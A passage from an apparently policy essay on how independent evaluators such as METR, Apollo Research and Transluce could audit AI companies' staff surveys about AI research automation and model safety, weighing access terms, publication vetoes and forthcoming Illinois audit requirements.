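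Organisations that already evaluate AI models could do the audit if they are independent enough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Other business ties matter too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator working inside the company, although the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. Even if Accenture audited a survey of Anthropic's staff honestly, sceptics would have an obvious reason to dismiss its verdict.

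### Proposals for regular staff surveys

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research. Two of them are staff surveys. One asks researchers how much AI tools speed up their work, how many hours a week the tools save them and how far the tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. The other asks what part AI played in major decisions, such as launching a training run or releasing a model, and what human oversight it had.

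They want companies to use the productivity survey to see whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. This requires results by team, so a company with a small safety team could easily publish a result based on only a few people. They expect low response rates and survey fatigue to be the main difficulty. Combining several teams into large groups would help, as would asking few questions on a fixed schedule.

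Chan and colleagues suggest that outside bodies design both surveys. This could improve the wording and make it easier to compare companies. But a body that only writes the questions never sees the answers, so readers would still have to trust each company on all five checks.

The survey about decisions is more sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly of industry-wide aggregates. The Boston method could produce such aggregates, though a government still couldn't tell whether the companies' figures were true.

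They also suggest building this survey into the approval process for major decisions. That should produce a high response rate, but perhaps only five or ten people approve a large training run, and the company knows who they are. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. People who answer under their own names, in a process their employer runs, would have even more reason to understate it. The version for 16 people, with answers going straight to an auditor, would suit this survey better.

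### What outside evaluators can ask staff

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could audit a staff survey if they could see the answers and speak privately with respondents. METR had already set a modest precedent by interviewing key employees for its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report.

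The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking, on 5 October, strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings. Survey records aren't among the exclusions Reuters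 lists, so METR could plausibly ask for the individual answers behind Anthropic's next staff survey.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. For a survey audit, such interviews should take place away from company laptops and offices.

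For METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal August report and did not use the new access. They worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but expected different terms in future.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and can choose which staff those teams speak with. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support part of the objection.

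Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance the employees Apollo may speak with. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with more people. But an auditor couldn't use this arrangement to check a random sample of respondents, because the employer would help decide who was in the sample and could learn who had come forward.

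The rules on publication are a bigger obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If Apollo asked 40 researchers whether a model was safe to release and 25 said no, it would apparently need OpenAI's attestation to publish that count, because an opinion usually leaves no independent evidence. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

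Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms cover models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents, but don't mention staff interviews or survey answers. Transluce can ask for more and will publish which requests OpenAI refused, so if it asked for survey records, the public would learn whether OpenAI refused.

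Staff surveys would fit into a kind of project that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) already proposes, in which evaluators try to confirm or disprove developers' specific safety claims. A company makes such a claim when it cites "None of 16 staff believed the model meets the threshold" to argue that a model is safe.

All of this access is voluntary. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, which could give auditors a firmer basis for demanding evidence. Their access to survey records would depend on what the audit has to cover, and they would have the strongest case if a developer had used a survey to show that it followed its own safety rules. But a developer could avoid showing auditors what its staff think by no longer surveying them, unless the law also required the survey.
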